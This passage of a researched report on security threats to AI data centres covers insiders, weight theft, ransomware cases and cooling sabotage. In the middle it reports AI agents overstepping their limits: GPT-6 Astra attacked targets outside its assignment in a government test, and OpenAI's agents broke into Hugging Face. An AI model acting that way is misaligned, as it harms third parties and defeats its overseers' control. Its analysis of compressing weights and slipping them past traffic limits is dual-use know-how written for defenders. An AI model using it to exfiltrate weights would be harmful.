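An operator can open a contractor's remote connection only for the length of a job, limit it to one system, and require each technician to log in under their own name. A stricter option is a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The contractor can then see readings remotely but has to come to the site to change anything, which slows repairs. Tenable also warns that a cloud-connected sensor or camera can accidentally link networks that look separate.

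### Recruited employees and false hires

Insiders do not need to exploit a technical flaw, because administrators already have logins, and electricians and guards can touch equipment that no remote attacker can reach. Foreign intelligence services and criminals can recruit insiders with money or threats. Other insiders act on their own initiative or to benefit another company, as the former Google engineer who took trade secrets did.

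North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies, with helpers in the United States who received the company laptops and kept them running. Employers give remote staff who help manage an AI cluster the kind of access that Volt Typhoon has to steal.

Fast construction makes vetting harder. Builders and maintenance firms bring in people the operator did not choose, and AI developers compete for a few specialists. A background check covers only a person's past, and a private company cannot consult intelligence files. Excluding people by nationality would turn away many honest engineers and still miss a citizen who takes a bribe.

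In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI systems, and for governments to share classified warnings with AI developers. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second in their ranking by importance, while vetting was not in the top ten.

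Vetting is not enough on its own. Meeting remote hires in person before giving them access makes a false identity harder to maintain. For other staff, requiring a second person to approve actions such as deleting checkpoints limits the damage a dishonest colleague can do, just as it limits the damage from a stolen login. This safeguard fails if two insiders cooperate, or if the second person approves every request without reading it.

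### What AI adds to the attacker's side

AI makes several of these routes easier to use. WilmerHale expects less sophisticated attackers outside governments to benefit most. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the tasks leading models complete in 80% of attempts were doubling in length every 4.2 months. The figure is based on tests by the research organisation METR, which cover more than hacking and measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The MegaRAC flaw had been public for almost one such doubling period when CISA listed it.

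The institute also tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended facility, but the result supports counting AI agents as possible insiders, as Guo and Tomlinson do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

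AI may also help attackers deceive staff. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the institute and Oxford University, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Asking for a donation is different from talking an employee into resetting a password, but AI is likely to make attackers' emails and job applications more convincing.

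RAND based its security levels on the assumption that few attackers have advanced skills. If a small criminal group can get those skills from an AI model, a facility that meets SL2 may face attacks that RAND expected only from stronger groups.

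## Espionage: stealing models, methods and data

A spy inside an AI data centre may want model weights, training methods, training data or customer data. The size of each target largely determines how an operator can protect it. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or pass it on in conversation, and sending a file that large out unnoticed is hard. But an engineer who knows which training methods worked and which failed can take that knowledge to a competitor without copying anything.

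| Target | Where it exists | Can someone carry it in their head? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files | No | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing traffic |
| Methods | Code, documents, employees' knowledge | Often | Access for fewer people, separation between projects |
| Training data | Huge collections with small valuable parts | Only fragments | Traffic limits for the bulk, stricter access to the valuable parts |
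| Customers' data | Questions, uploaded files, saved records | Single facts | Encryption, early deletion, access logs |

Training data can take up even more space than weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) say in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the open model Qwen2 was trained on 7 trillion tokens, or 28 terabytes at about four bytes per token. Much of a training set usually comes from the public web, so a spy may want only the small part that experts wrote for the developer. Customers' data is worth stealing in even smaller amounts. A single patient's record may be a few kilobytes, and a traffic limit strict enough to stop its theft would also stop the hospital from getting the model's answers.

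### Thirteen minutes or three months

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. The time a thief needs to copy it, in seconds, is 8 trillion divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
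| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Limiting outgoing traffic, which RAND recommends from SL4, gives defenders more time to notice a theft. At 10 gigabits a second, the theft could be over before anyone has read the first alarm, whereas at 1 megabit a second it would take three months. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have more than 10 gigabytes, whatever flaw they used to get in. The operator can therefore limit a theft without knowing every flaw. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if nobody detects the intruder.

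Their draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the protected area. A site that only trains models can easily meet this condition, but a popular public service may not. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes. That is 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a language model can compress text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of its size. The service would then send 300 gigabytes a day, still enough to smuggle out the whole model in just over three days.

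Dividing the service among separate groups of servers makes the limit useful again. If 100 groups shared the traffic equally, each would need to send only 3 gigabytes a day, and a thief confined to one group would need 333 days to copy the file. A thief who controlled ten groups could copy a different part from each and finish in about a month. Images, speech and video also make strict limits harder to keep. Brown and colleagues estimate that adding one image a day multiplies each user's traffic by 51.

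Rinberg and colleagues propose a much tighter limit for the most capable models. The large model would answer only yes or no, and a smaller model outside the protected area would ask the questions and write the reply. In their tests, ten such answers closed 23% to 72% of the gap between a small and a large model on easier problems, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These results are probably too favourable, because the large model was given the correct solution. On the easier problems, the small model also did about as well when it answered its own questions.

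### Compression and patience

A thief can compress the weights before sending them, and can compress them further than developers do, because the thief doesn't need a version that runs quickly and can accept damage and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues estimate that this can make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller. In their main test, they reduced a small model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its original size. After repair, it scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

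The model in the example above already uses 8 bits per parameter, so the same compression would make it about seven times smaller and cut the 93 days to 13. It is uncertain whether this works for frontier models. The test model had 1.5 billion parameters, and one with 7 billion lost more of its ability, though it also received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but they measured the errors in the weights and did not fully test how well the largest models worked after compression. An operator would still be wise to base its limit on the compressed size.

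Compression also gives defenders less time to notice the theft. If the daily chance of detection is a constant *p*, a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Brown and colleagues apply this to a thief who steals a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, by hiding the data in text answers to 200,000 accounts. On their assumptions, the theft would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression, which would leave a noticeably weaker copy. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. With a 1% daily chance, the thief would succeed only 15% of the time even with compression. The 0.1% is an assumption, and better monitoring could change the result as much as a stricter limit.

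A patient thief can also stay below a limit on transfer speed. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years, and over five years 51 kilobits a second is enough to send a terabyte. By then the model would be long out of date. The limit therefore has to be low enough that the theft takes longer than the model stays worth stealing, and the operator needs to track the total volume sent over months as well as the speed. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues calls for this tracking, and for monitoring for data hidden in ordinary traffic.

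### Small files and other exits

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is usually reasonable, because a model's layers depend on each other. But developers often specialise a model with an adapter, a small file that adjusts the weights for one task. If the underlying model is openly available, a thief needs to steal only the adapter. Sending a 100-megabyte adapter at 1 megabit a second takes about 13 minutes, the same time as sending a terabyte at 10 gigabits a second.

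Thieves may bypass the main connection. IAPS also lists management networks and covert channels as ways to get data out. A limit on the main connection does little if the network linking the BMCs has its own, faster route to the internet. Someone with access to the building may be able to carry out a storage drive in a pocket.

The owner also needs an exception to the limit, because sending its own finished model to an inference site at 1 megabit a second would take three months. It could use a faster connection or a courier, and a spy will look for either. An intruder can also hide stolen data in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers against what the model should have produced, which limits how fast an intruder can leak data undetected.

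### Confidential computing and side channels

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or moving through a network, because anyone who copies it can't use it without the key. But accelerators can generally calculate only with unencrypted numbers, so a server has to decrypt the model's weights and the user's question before it can answer. An intruder with full administrator rights on an ordinary server can then read both from memory.

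Confidential computing isolates data in a protected area while it is in use. Before the data's owner hands over the decryption key, the hardware sends the owner a signed report on which software is running in that area, a step called attestation. A hospital can check that only approved software will handle its patients' records, and a developer can refuse to send its weights to a server that someone has altered. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

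Even then, the data is readable inside the protected area while the chip processes it, so a flaw in the approved software may leak it. Confidential computing also cannot protect an answer once it reaches the user, or a method that an engineer remembers. It doesn't keep the server running, so it offers little protection against extortion or sabotage.

Side-channel attacks exploit the physical traces of a calculation. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it processes. An attacker who measures them over many repetitions can average out the noise and work out a secret, such as an encryption key. This can work even if the model's weights stay encrypted in memory. IAPS thinks that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks, but manufacturers keep the designs secret, so independent researchers can hardly check. Many of these attacks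 require an instrument close to the machine, which makes them more practical for staff, contractors and suppliers than for a distant hacker.

Reading a terabyte this way would be very slow, so keys are the more likely target. A typical key is 256 bits long, and even a connection limited to 1 megabit a second can send it in less than a thousandth of a second. A spy who has already copied an encrypted backup can then use the key to decrypt the weights. Operators therefore need to apply traffic limits to encrypted copies too.

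### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and decided not to tell the authorities. According to IAPS, the company had concluded that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. IAPS adds that most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents.

The company's reasoning is weak even if its conclusion was right. A victim often sees only the last computer in a chain, and Volt Typhoon made sure this computer was in the United States. An intelligence agency can compare one break-in with many others, but only if it learns of the break-in. A lone thief can also sell what they stole to a government.

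OpenAI acted differently in July 2026, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach exposed internal datasets and users' login details, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement, Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports. This is not good evidence that the company now reports breaches more readily, because the victim was another company, which had made the attack public before OpenAI explained its part in it.

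### Linwei Ding and Google's infrastructure secrets

Much more is public about the theft of Google's methods, because it led to a criminal trial. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account. The first indictment cited more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages of material. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes the contents of the files as Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a network component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

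While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. One of Zhisuan's documents said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that when he was in China, an intern used his identification card to make it look as if he was in the office.

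A traffic limit designed to protect weights would not have stopped Ding. At 500 words a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, which takes 48 seconds to send at 1 megabit a second. His job gave him access, so he didn't need a stolen login. Google would have had a better chance of stopping him by setting an alarm for bulk copying to personal accounts or giving each engineer access to fewer documents.

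In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August, a federal judge threw out the economic espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

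The judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023. The convictions for trade-secret theft stood because they did not depend on a link to the Chinese government. Ding was a spy in the everyday sense, because he secretly copied confidential information for use elsewhere, but he no longer has an espionage conviction in the United States.

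On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The usual range is zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A sentence of this length may deter well-paid engineers, but it has little effect on governments that recruit them.

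### Have thieves taken model weights?

Ding took documents, and the attack on Hugging Face exposed datasets and login details. The public evidence of weight theft consists mainly of warnings and allegations. Alper reports that few cases of stolen weights have become known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters, in French, autumn 2026). According to the article, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights.

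In September 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that hackers were "increasingly targeting AI assets", including proprietary models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. This is evidence of attempts, but it does not establish that anyone has copied a frontier model. The broadest allegation of success still comes from Harris and Harris, who cite anonymous insiders describing regular theft by states.

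Distillation is indirect evidence against widespread theft of model weights by companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models. American agencies say that by mid-2026 the Chinese company Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). A company that already had the weights of these models could have generated the answers itself, without disguising its accounts. But an intelligence service might hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies, so distillation is only weak evidence about theft by states.

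### Few thefts, or few that anyone hears about?

A theft becomes public only if the victim detects it and someone then discloses it. If victims detect 20% of thefts and 25% of those become public, each theft has a 5% chance of becoming known. If both rates were 80%, the chance would be 64%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a lack of known thefts is weaker evidence that none occurred when detection and disclosure are rare. The table assumes that thefts are independent of each other.

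| Actual number of thefts | Chance that none becomes public, if each has a 5% chance | The same, if each has a 64% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | less than 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | less than 0.1% |

The shortage of public cases is better evidence against very frequent theft than against occasional theft. If thefts rarely become known, ten could easily go unreported, though fifty probably could not. Even three would be unlikely to stay secret if most thefts become known.

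The chance that a theft would become publicly known is probably low. The original file stays in place, and a state can run its copy on its own machines without anyone outside noticing. A developer may keep even a serious breach from the authorities, as OpenAI did in 2023. Some victims prefer not to know, as when lawyers at telecoms companies told staff not to look for Salt Typhoon. Developers also have investors and customers who might leave if they admitted a theft.

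A terabyte of model weights is much harder to move unnoticed than a few documents, and AI companies have many employees who might tell the press about a theft. Weights also become outdated quickly and need expensive machines to run, so thieves have less reason to take them than their training cost suggests. The evidence fits theft of a few models by a few states about as well as it fits no theft at all. It doesn't fit routine theft by many different attackers well, because some of them would probably have sold or published what they took.

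Complete answers to Khanna's questions would reveal thefts that companies have detected but not disclosed. Finding undetected thefts requires other methods. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. Investigators can use a watermark to identify a stolen model only if they obtain the weights, which they may never do if a state keeps them on its own servers.

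## Ransomware and extortion

Extortion attacks on data centres are easier to study than thefts of model weights, because an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid, while a victim may never notice a spy. Some extortion attacks also stay hidden because victims keep them quiet.

### From the first login to the demand

Attackers first need a way in. SANS, a security training organisation, lists deceptive emails, flaws in internet-facing services and misused remote-management tools among the methods of Qilin, a leading ransomware group. Once inside, attackers look for accounts that control many machines, and for backups they can delete. Many then copy valuable data to their own servers. Finally, they encrypt the victim's files, keep the key, and leave a note with a demand and a deadline.

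A gang does not have to do all this itself. Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) at Google describe how specialisation has made the business easier to enter. In ransomware as a service, a gang rents the locking software from its developers instead of writing it.

Attackers can lock data quickly, even when copying it would take days. OVHcloud's *Ransomware targeting VMware ESXi* (2023) describes an attack on servers that the French hosting company's customers ran themselves. The ransomware encrypted only a small part of each file, which made the file unusable, though data recovery tools could sometimes recover the rest.

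A victim with a good backup can wipe its machines and restore its files, which removes most of the pressure from locked files, but the backup doesn't protect data the attackers have already taken. ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, has given up encryption and relies on threats to publish stolen data, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters exposes data on Mytheresa, Zara, Carnival, 7-Eleven*. Such a threat can work even if the group holds less data than it claims. The FBI warned in May 2026 that ShinyHunters and others use "real or exaggerated claims" of access to get money, as TechTarget's *ShinyHunters threatens to leak One Medical Seniors patient data* (2026) reports.

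### Four attacks between 2019 and 2024

| Victim | Demand | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyrusOne, United States, 2019 | Not published | Outages for six customers whose systems it managed | Customers who only rented space were unaffected |
| Equinix, United States, 2020 | $4.5 million, according to press reports | Some internal company systems | Data centres kept running |
| CloudNordic, Denmark, 2023 | Reportedly six bitcoins, then about $157,000 | All systems down | Most customers lost all their data |
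| Indonesia's temporary national data centre, 2024 | $8 million | Disruption at more than 200 public bodies, including immigration checks at airports | Attackers gave away the key after about two weeks |

How far the attackers got mattered more than the size of the company. Equinix said its data centres and managed services stayed fully operational, according to ITPro's *Data centre provider Equinix hit by ransomware*. The attackers apparently could not get from the company's own systems into those that served customers.

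The Danish hosting provider CloudNordic lost customer data in a ransomware attack. SiliconANGLE's *Hosting provider CloudNordic loses customer data in ransomware attack* (2023) reports that the company was moving servers between data centres and that some of them were already infected. According to CyberMaterial, the attackers reached the administrative systems, the storage and the backups, so CloudNordic could not use its backups. It refused to pay, and CPO Magazine's *Ransomware attack on Danish hosting providers causes almost complete data loss* reports that a second Danish provider hit in the attack also refused.

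Indonesia's government also refused to pay. An official told parliament that 98% of the data at the site had no backup, so the country could have lost most of it if the gang had not apologised and released the decryption key.

### IDC Frontier and the extortion cases of 2026

At about 3:40 a.m. on 7 October 2026, virtual servers at the Japanese cloud company IDC Frontier stopped and would not restart. A virtual server is a computer simulated in software, and one physical machine can run many of them. According to @IT's Japanese account of the attack, *クラウドの「中枢」を奪われたら何が起きる？*, the intruders exploited a flaw in the login software of the website where customers manage their servers. They then gained administrator rights over the system that runs the virtual servers and locked the servers of 495 companies and local authorities.

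IDC Frontier began to investigate a possible cyberattack at 6:20, closed the website at 6:48 and disconnected the affected storage at 7:00. This may have been far too late, because people claiming to be the attackers said in messages that they had locked 3.6 petabytes (3,600 terabytes) in seven minutes and deleted 554,153 snapshots, which are saved copies of a server's storage, according to Cybernews' *Cyberattack on Japanese cloud firm hits railways, police and food suppliers*. @IT's *一部顧客のデータは復旧困難 IDCフロンティアにランサムウェア、495社・自治体に影響* (2026) notes that the company did not confirm these figures when they appeared.

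IDC Frontier first expected that customers could restore data only from their own backups, but a week after the attack it found that it could retrieve data for 194 customers who had used its snapshot function, according to Mynavi News' *IDCFクラウド障害、一部データを復元へ 不正アクセス対応で進展* (2026). By 20 October the number had risen to 206, or 42% of affected customers. The company began returning the data ten days after the attack. It said it had not contacted, negotiated with or paid the attackers, and had found no sign that data had left the locked servers.

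Two other cases in 2026 centred on the publication of stolen data. In August, ShinyHunters demanded $13 million from CyrusOne, the company from the 2019 case. The group claimed to have floor plans, electrical diagrams, door-access records and inventories of physical keys, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*. If it did, CyrusOne can change its locks but not the layout of its buildings. The group later published data that supports only part of its claim. The data included 373,000 email addresses, and Have I Been Pwned's *CyrusOne Data Breach*, an entry in a public register of leaks, describes it as mostly business contact details, along with support tickets and other information about the company's operations.

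In October, attackers installed malicious software on rented desktops hosted by the Japanese company GMO and took customers' data. They demanded about $50 million, GMO refused, and the data leaked. The attackers locked nothing, but there was still an outage because GMO gradually shut down and cleaned as many as 26,739 at-risk servers, as TechRadar's *Japanese internet giant GMO tells customers to shut down and disconnect PCs* reports.

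### What attackers could hold hostage in an AI facility

These cases involved ordinary servers. Attackers would have more to target in an AI data centre. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| What attackers lock or take | What restores service | How long that may take |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' storage | Clean machines and a copy the attackers could not reach | Days to weeks |
| Orchestration software, which assigns jobs to servers | Rebuilt management servers and new logins | Days to weeks |
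| Checkpoints | An isolated copy, or else a new training run | Minutes to hours with a copy, up to months without one |
| Cooling controls | Manual operation, then reinstalled controllers | Hours to days, or months if equipment is damaged |
| Model weights, if only copied | Nothing needs restoring | No outage, but also no way to undo the theft |

The speed of the connection to the backup limits how quickly storage can be restored. Copying back 3.6 petabytes takes about 3.3 days at 100 gigabits a second and 33 days at 10 gigabits a second, not including time to check the data. Management software is much smaller, but an operator must be sure the intruder no longer has access before reconnecting it. Three weeks after the attack, IDC Frontier's customer website was still offline, and its staff were starting and stopping servers on customers' behalf.

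If an intruder deletes the hourly checkpoints, the developer has to go back to the last copy that the intruder could not reach. If the developer makes an isolated copy once a week, an attack could destroy up to seven days of work, worth about $160 million on 100,000 B200s at the rental price used earlier. A daily copy would reduce that to about $23 million. Hirst, in *Securing the factory floor of the digital economy*, recommends immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete for a set period, and practice in restoring them. A backup that staff have never tried to restore may turn out to be incomplete.

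Extortion through the cooling system remains hypothetical. A legal article on Mondaq warns of overheated GPUs but cites no case. Criminals would have less leverage if technicians could run the pumps by hand.

### No confirmed attack on a training cluster

As of early December 2026, no ransomware attack on an AI training cluster appears to be publicly confirmed. The closest case is ENCFORGE, a program built for such attacks, which Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER evolves*. It looks for about 180 types of file, including common formats for checkpoints, weights and training data. Sysdig, the security company Clark works for, attributes the program to JadePuffer, an attacker that uses an AI agent to carry out its break-ins. ENCFORGE locks files but has no function for sending them out.

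Clark names no victim. The attacker returned to the same machine after Sysdig published its first report, and Clark mentions "planted" text in the earlier attack, so the machine may have been a decoy that researchers were watching. Clark also says encrypted models cannot be restored, which is true only for a victim without a usable backup. The estimated retraining cost of $75,000 to $500,000 per model is for models that companies have adapted for their own use, and frontier models cost thousands of times more.

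In May 2026, a criminal group tried to extort $25,000 from the French AI developer Mistral AI over about 450 stolen collections of source code, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). Mistral confirmed the breach but said the code was not central to its work. The low price suggests that the thieves did not expect to get much for the code. There is no public case of extortion over stolen model weights.

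Attackers have taken over a management system and stolen an AI company's code, and a tool for locking models exists. It is an inference that someone will combine these against a large training run. This may not have happened yet partly because criminals have simpler ways to make money from AI computing. They break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to the AI models there. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that this has left some victims with bills of up to $1 million. The criminals don't need to negotiate with the victim, though the scheme ends when the victim notices the bill.

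### When paying looks cheaper

For a victim whose systems are locked, the purely financial case for paying depends on how much time a working key would save. Let *L* be the daily loss, *R* the days to recovery without paying, *K* the days to recovery with a working key, and *p* the chance that the key works. If the victim works on its own recovery in the meantime, paying a demand *D* is cheaper when

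*D* < *p* × *L* × (*R* − *K*).

The table applies this to 100,000 B200s that would otherwise be in constant use, so each day of downtime loses $22.8 million. The recovery times and probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Days without key / with key | Highest worthwhile payment if *p* = 20% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | 3 / 3 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Slow backups | 10 / 5 | $23 million | $57 million | $91 million |
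| Management systems need rebuilding | 21 / 7 | $64 million | $160 million | $255 million |
| No checkpoint left, 30 days into a run | 40 / 5 | $160 million | $399 million | $638 million |

A decryption key is worth nothing to a victim with tested backups, because the victim has to clean its machines either way. For a victim without them, idle accelerators cost so much that the ransoms demanded so far look small. A victim with slow backups would save money on average by paying $13 million, even if the key had only a 12% chance of working. An attacker can make the same calculation and demand more. But the largest amounts in the table are probably unrealistic, because a single payment of $399 million would equal almost half of what victims worldwide paid in 2025. That total was about $820 million, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware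 payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026).

The victim also has to guess *p*. It can ask the attackers to unlock a few files as a test, which shows that they have a key but not that it will work on everything. In JadePuffer's first attack, the AI agent encrypted more than 1,300 records with a key it never stored, according to ManageEngine, and Forkast reports that the payment address did not work. *p* was therefore zero, whatever the victim paid. ENCFORGE fixes that fault by keeping the key in a form the attacker can recover, which makes it more dangerous but payment more likely to work.

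The formula does not apply when attackers threaten to publish stolen files. The victim then pays for a promise to delete the files, and cannot check whether the attackers have kept a copy. Paying is a poor choice for a developer whose weights are stolen, because the thieves could take the ransom and still sell the weights to a government.

In a shared facility, the operator's loss can also differ from its customers'. Operators usually cap their liability by contract, but Mondaq's *Cyber Risk Poses Some Unique Challenges For The Evolving Data Centre Industry* warns that these caps may not hold against people who have no contract with the operator. An operator whose cap does hold may refuse to pay even though its customers would lose far more than the ransom.

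### Should governments ban payments?

Even when paying a ransom makes sense for the victim, it helps to finance the next attack. A ban on payments is meant to prevent this by giving criminals less reason to attack organisations that cannot pay. On 3 December 2026, the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The ban is expected to apply whether attackers lock systems or threaten to publish data. Medium and large businesses would have to report attacks within 72 hours, but private companies outside the ban could still pay, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. The government has given no timetable for the legislation.

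Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to an earlier public consultation supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covers. These figures measure opinion, but the actual deterrent effect depends on how much attackers expect to earn. If 30% of victims pay a $13 million demand, a gang can expect $3.9 million per attack. If a ban reduces that share to 5%, the gang can still expect $650,000, which may be well above the cost of breaking in.

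Most gangs do not choose victims by country. Help Net Security reports that some participants at a 2025 workshop held by the think tank RUSI doubted that a British ban on ransom payments would reduce attacks much, because British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT expects gangs to move on to companies that can still pay. He warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* that a ban could criminalise desperate victims or leave those who obey it with long outages.

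The objection about long outages is strongest where lives depend on a service, as in a hospital without access to patient records, and weaker for a data centre company that could have afforded isolated backups. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, doubts that a limited ban would stop attacks, but thinks it could push organisations to prepare better. Better preparation may be the main benefit for AI data centres, since a company that knows it cannot buy a decryption key has more reason to test its backups. The government could also require those tests directly and still let victims pay if their backups fail.

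Requiring victims to report ransom payments is less drastic than banning them. A 2022 US law provides for reports within 24 hours but does not ban payments in general. Paying can already be illegal if the recipient is under sanctions. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office.

It is unclear how the British ban would work in a shared AI data centre. Britain has counted data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, but the announcement of the ban does not mention them. If the ban applied to the operator and not to the AI developer that rents its machines, criminals could send their demand to the developer, which could still pay to unlock its checkpoints.

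## Sabotage through software and control systems

Like a spy, a saboteur can keep an attack secret, and the victim may mistake it for an equipment fault. How soon the victim notices depends on whether the attack affects the building's power and cooling, the computing service or the model in training.

| Target | What an attacker could change | What the operator would notice | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
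| Power and cooling | Settings of pumps, valves, cooling units or backup power | Alarms and a shutdown, often within minutes | Downtime, possibly damaged equipment |
| Computing service | Job scheduling, networks, server settings | Crashes, frozen jobs, slow machines | Hours or days of computing |
| Model in training | Calculations, checkpoints or training data | Possibly nothing for weeks | A faulty model or a repeated run |

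### Why a cooling failure stops accelerators so quickly

A rack of the newest accelerators can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, as much as fifty electric heaters. Air cannot carry that heat away fast enough, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on top of the chips.

Warming a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 kilojoules, and a 100-kilowatt rack releases 100 kilojoules every second. If the rack and its pipes hold 50 litres and no heat leaves them, the water warms by 30 degrees in about a minute. If the pumps stop, only the water next to the chips absorbs the heat. If that is five litres, it would warm by 30 degrees in about six seconds. These rough estimates ignore the heat the metal absorbs. An ordinary 10-kilowatt rack with the same amount of water would take ten times as long.

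Nobody can reach a pump room in six seconds, so the accelerators need automatic protection. Sensors in the chips trigger a slowdown and then, at a fixed temperature, a shutdown. The shutdown causes an outage, but it can prevent hardware damage that would turn hours of downtime into months of waiting for replacements. These controls are most useful if an attacker who takes over the cooling system cannot also change them.

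Independent sensors matter because an attacker may falsify the readings that staff rely on. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Claroty demonstrated that a compromised refrigeration controller could switch off the cooling while reporting false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. In a data centre, a chip's own sensor would still register the heat even if the control-room screen showed a false reading.

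### The attack on French supermarkets

The attack on French supermarkets that WilmerHale cites came two months later, on the night of 11 October, and overheated refrigerators and freezers. It targeted small controllers that contractors can monitor and adjust over the internet, the same kind that data centres use for cooling. The attackers triggered defrosting, a normal function that melts ice by heating part of the system. They also lengthened the cycle from one hour to eight, which delayed the alarms, according to Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by *Le Monde*. In one store, the attack probably began at about 11 p.m., but nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a driver found the storage area flooded. The cold room had reached 50°C and set off a sprinkler.

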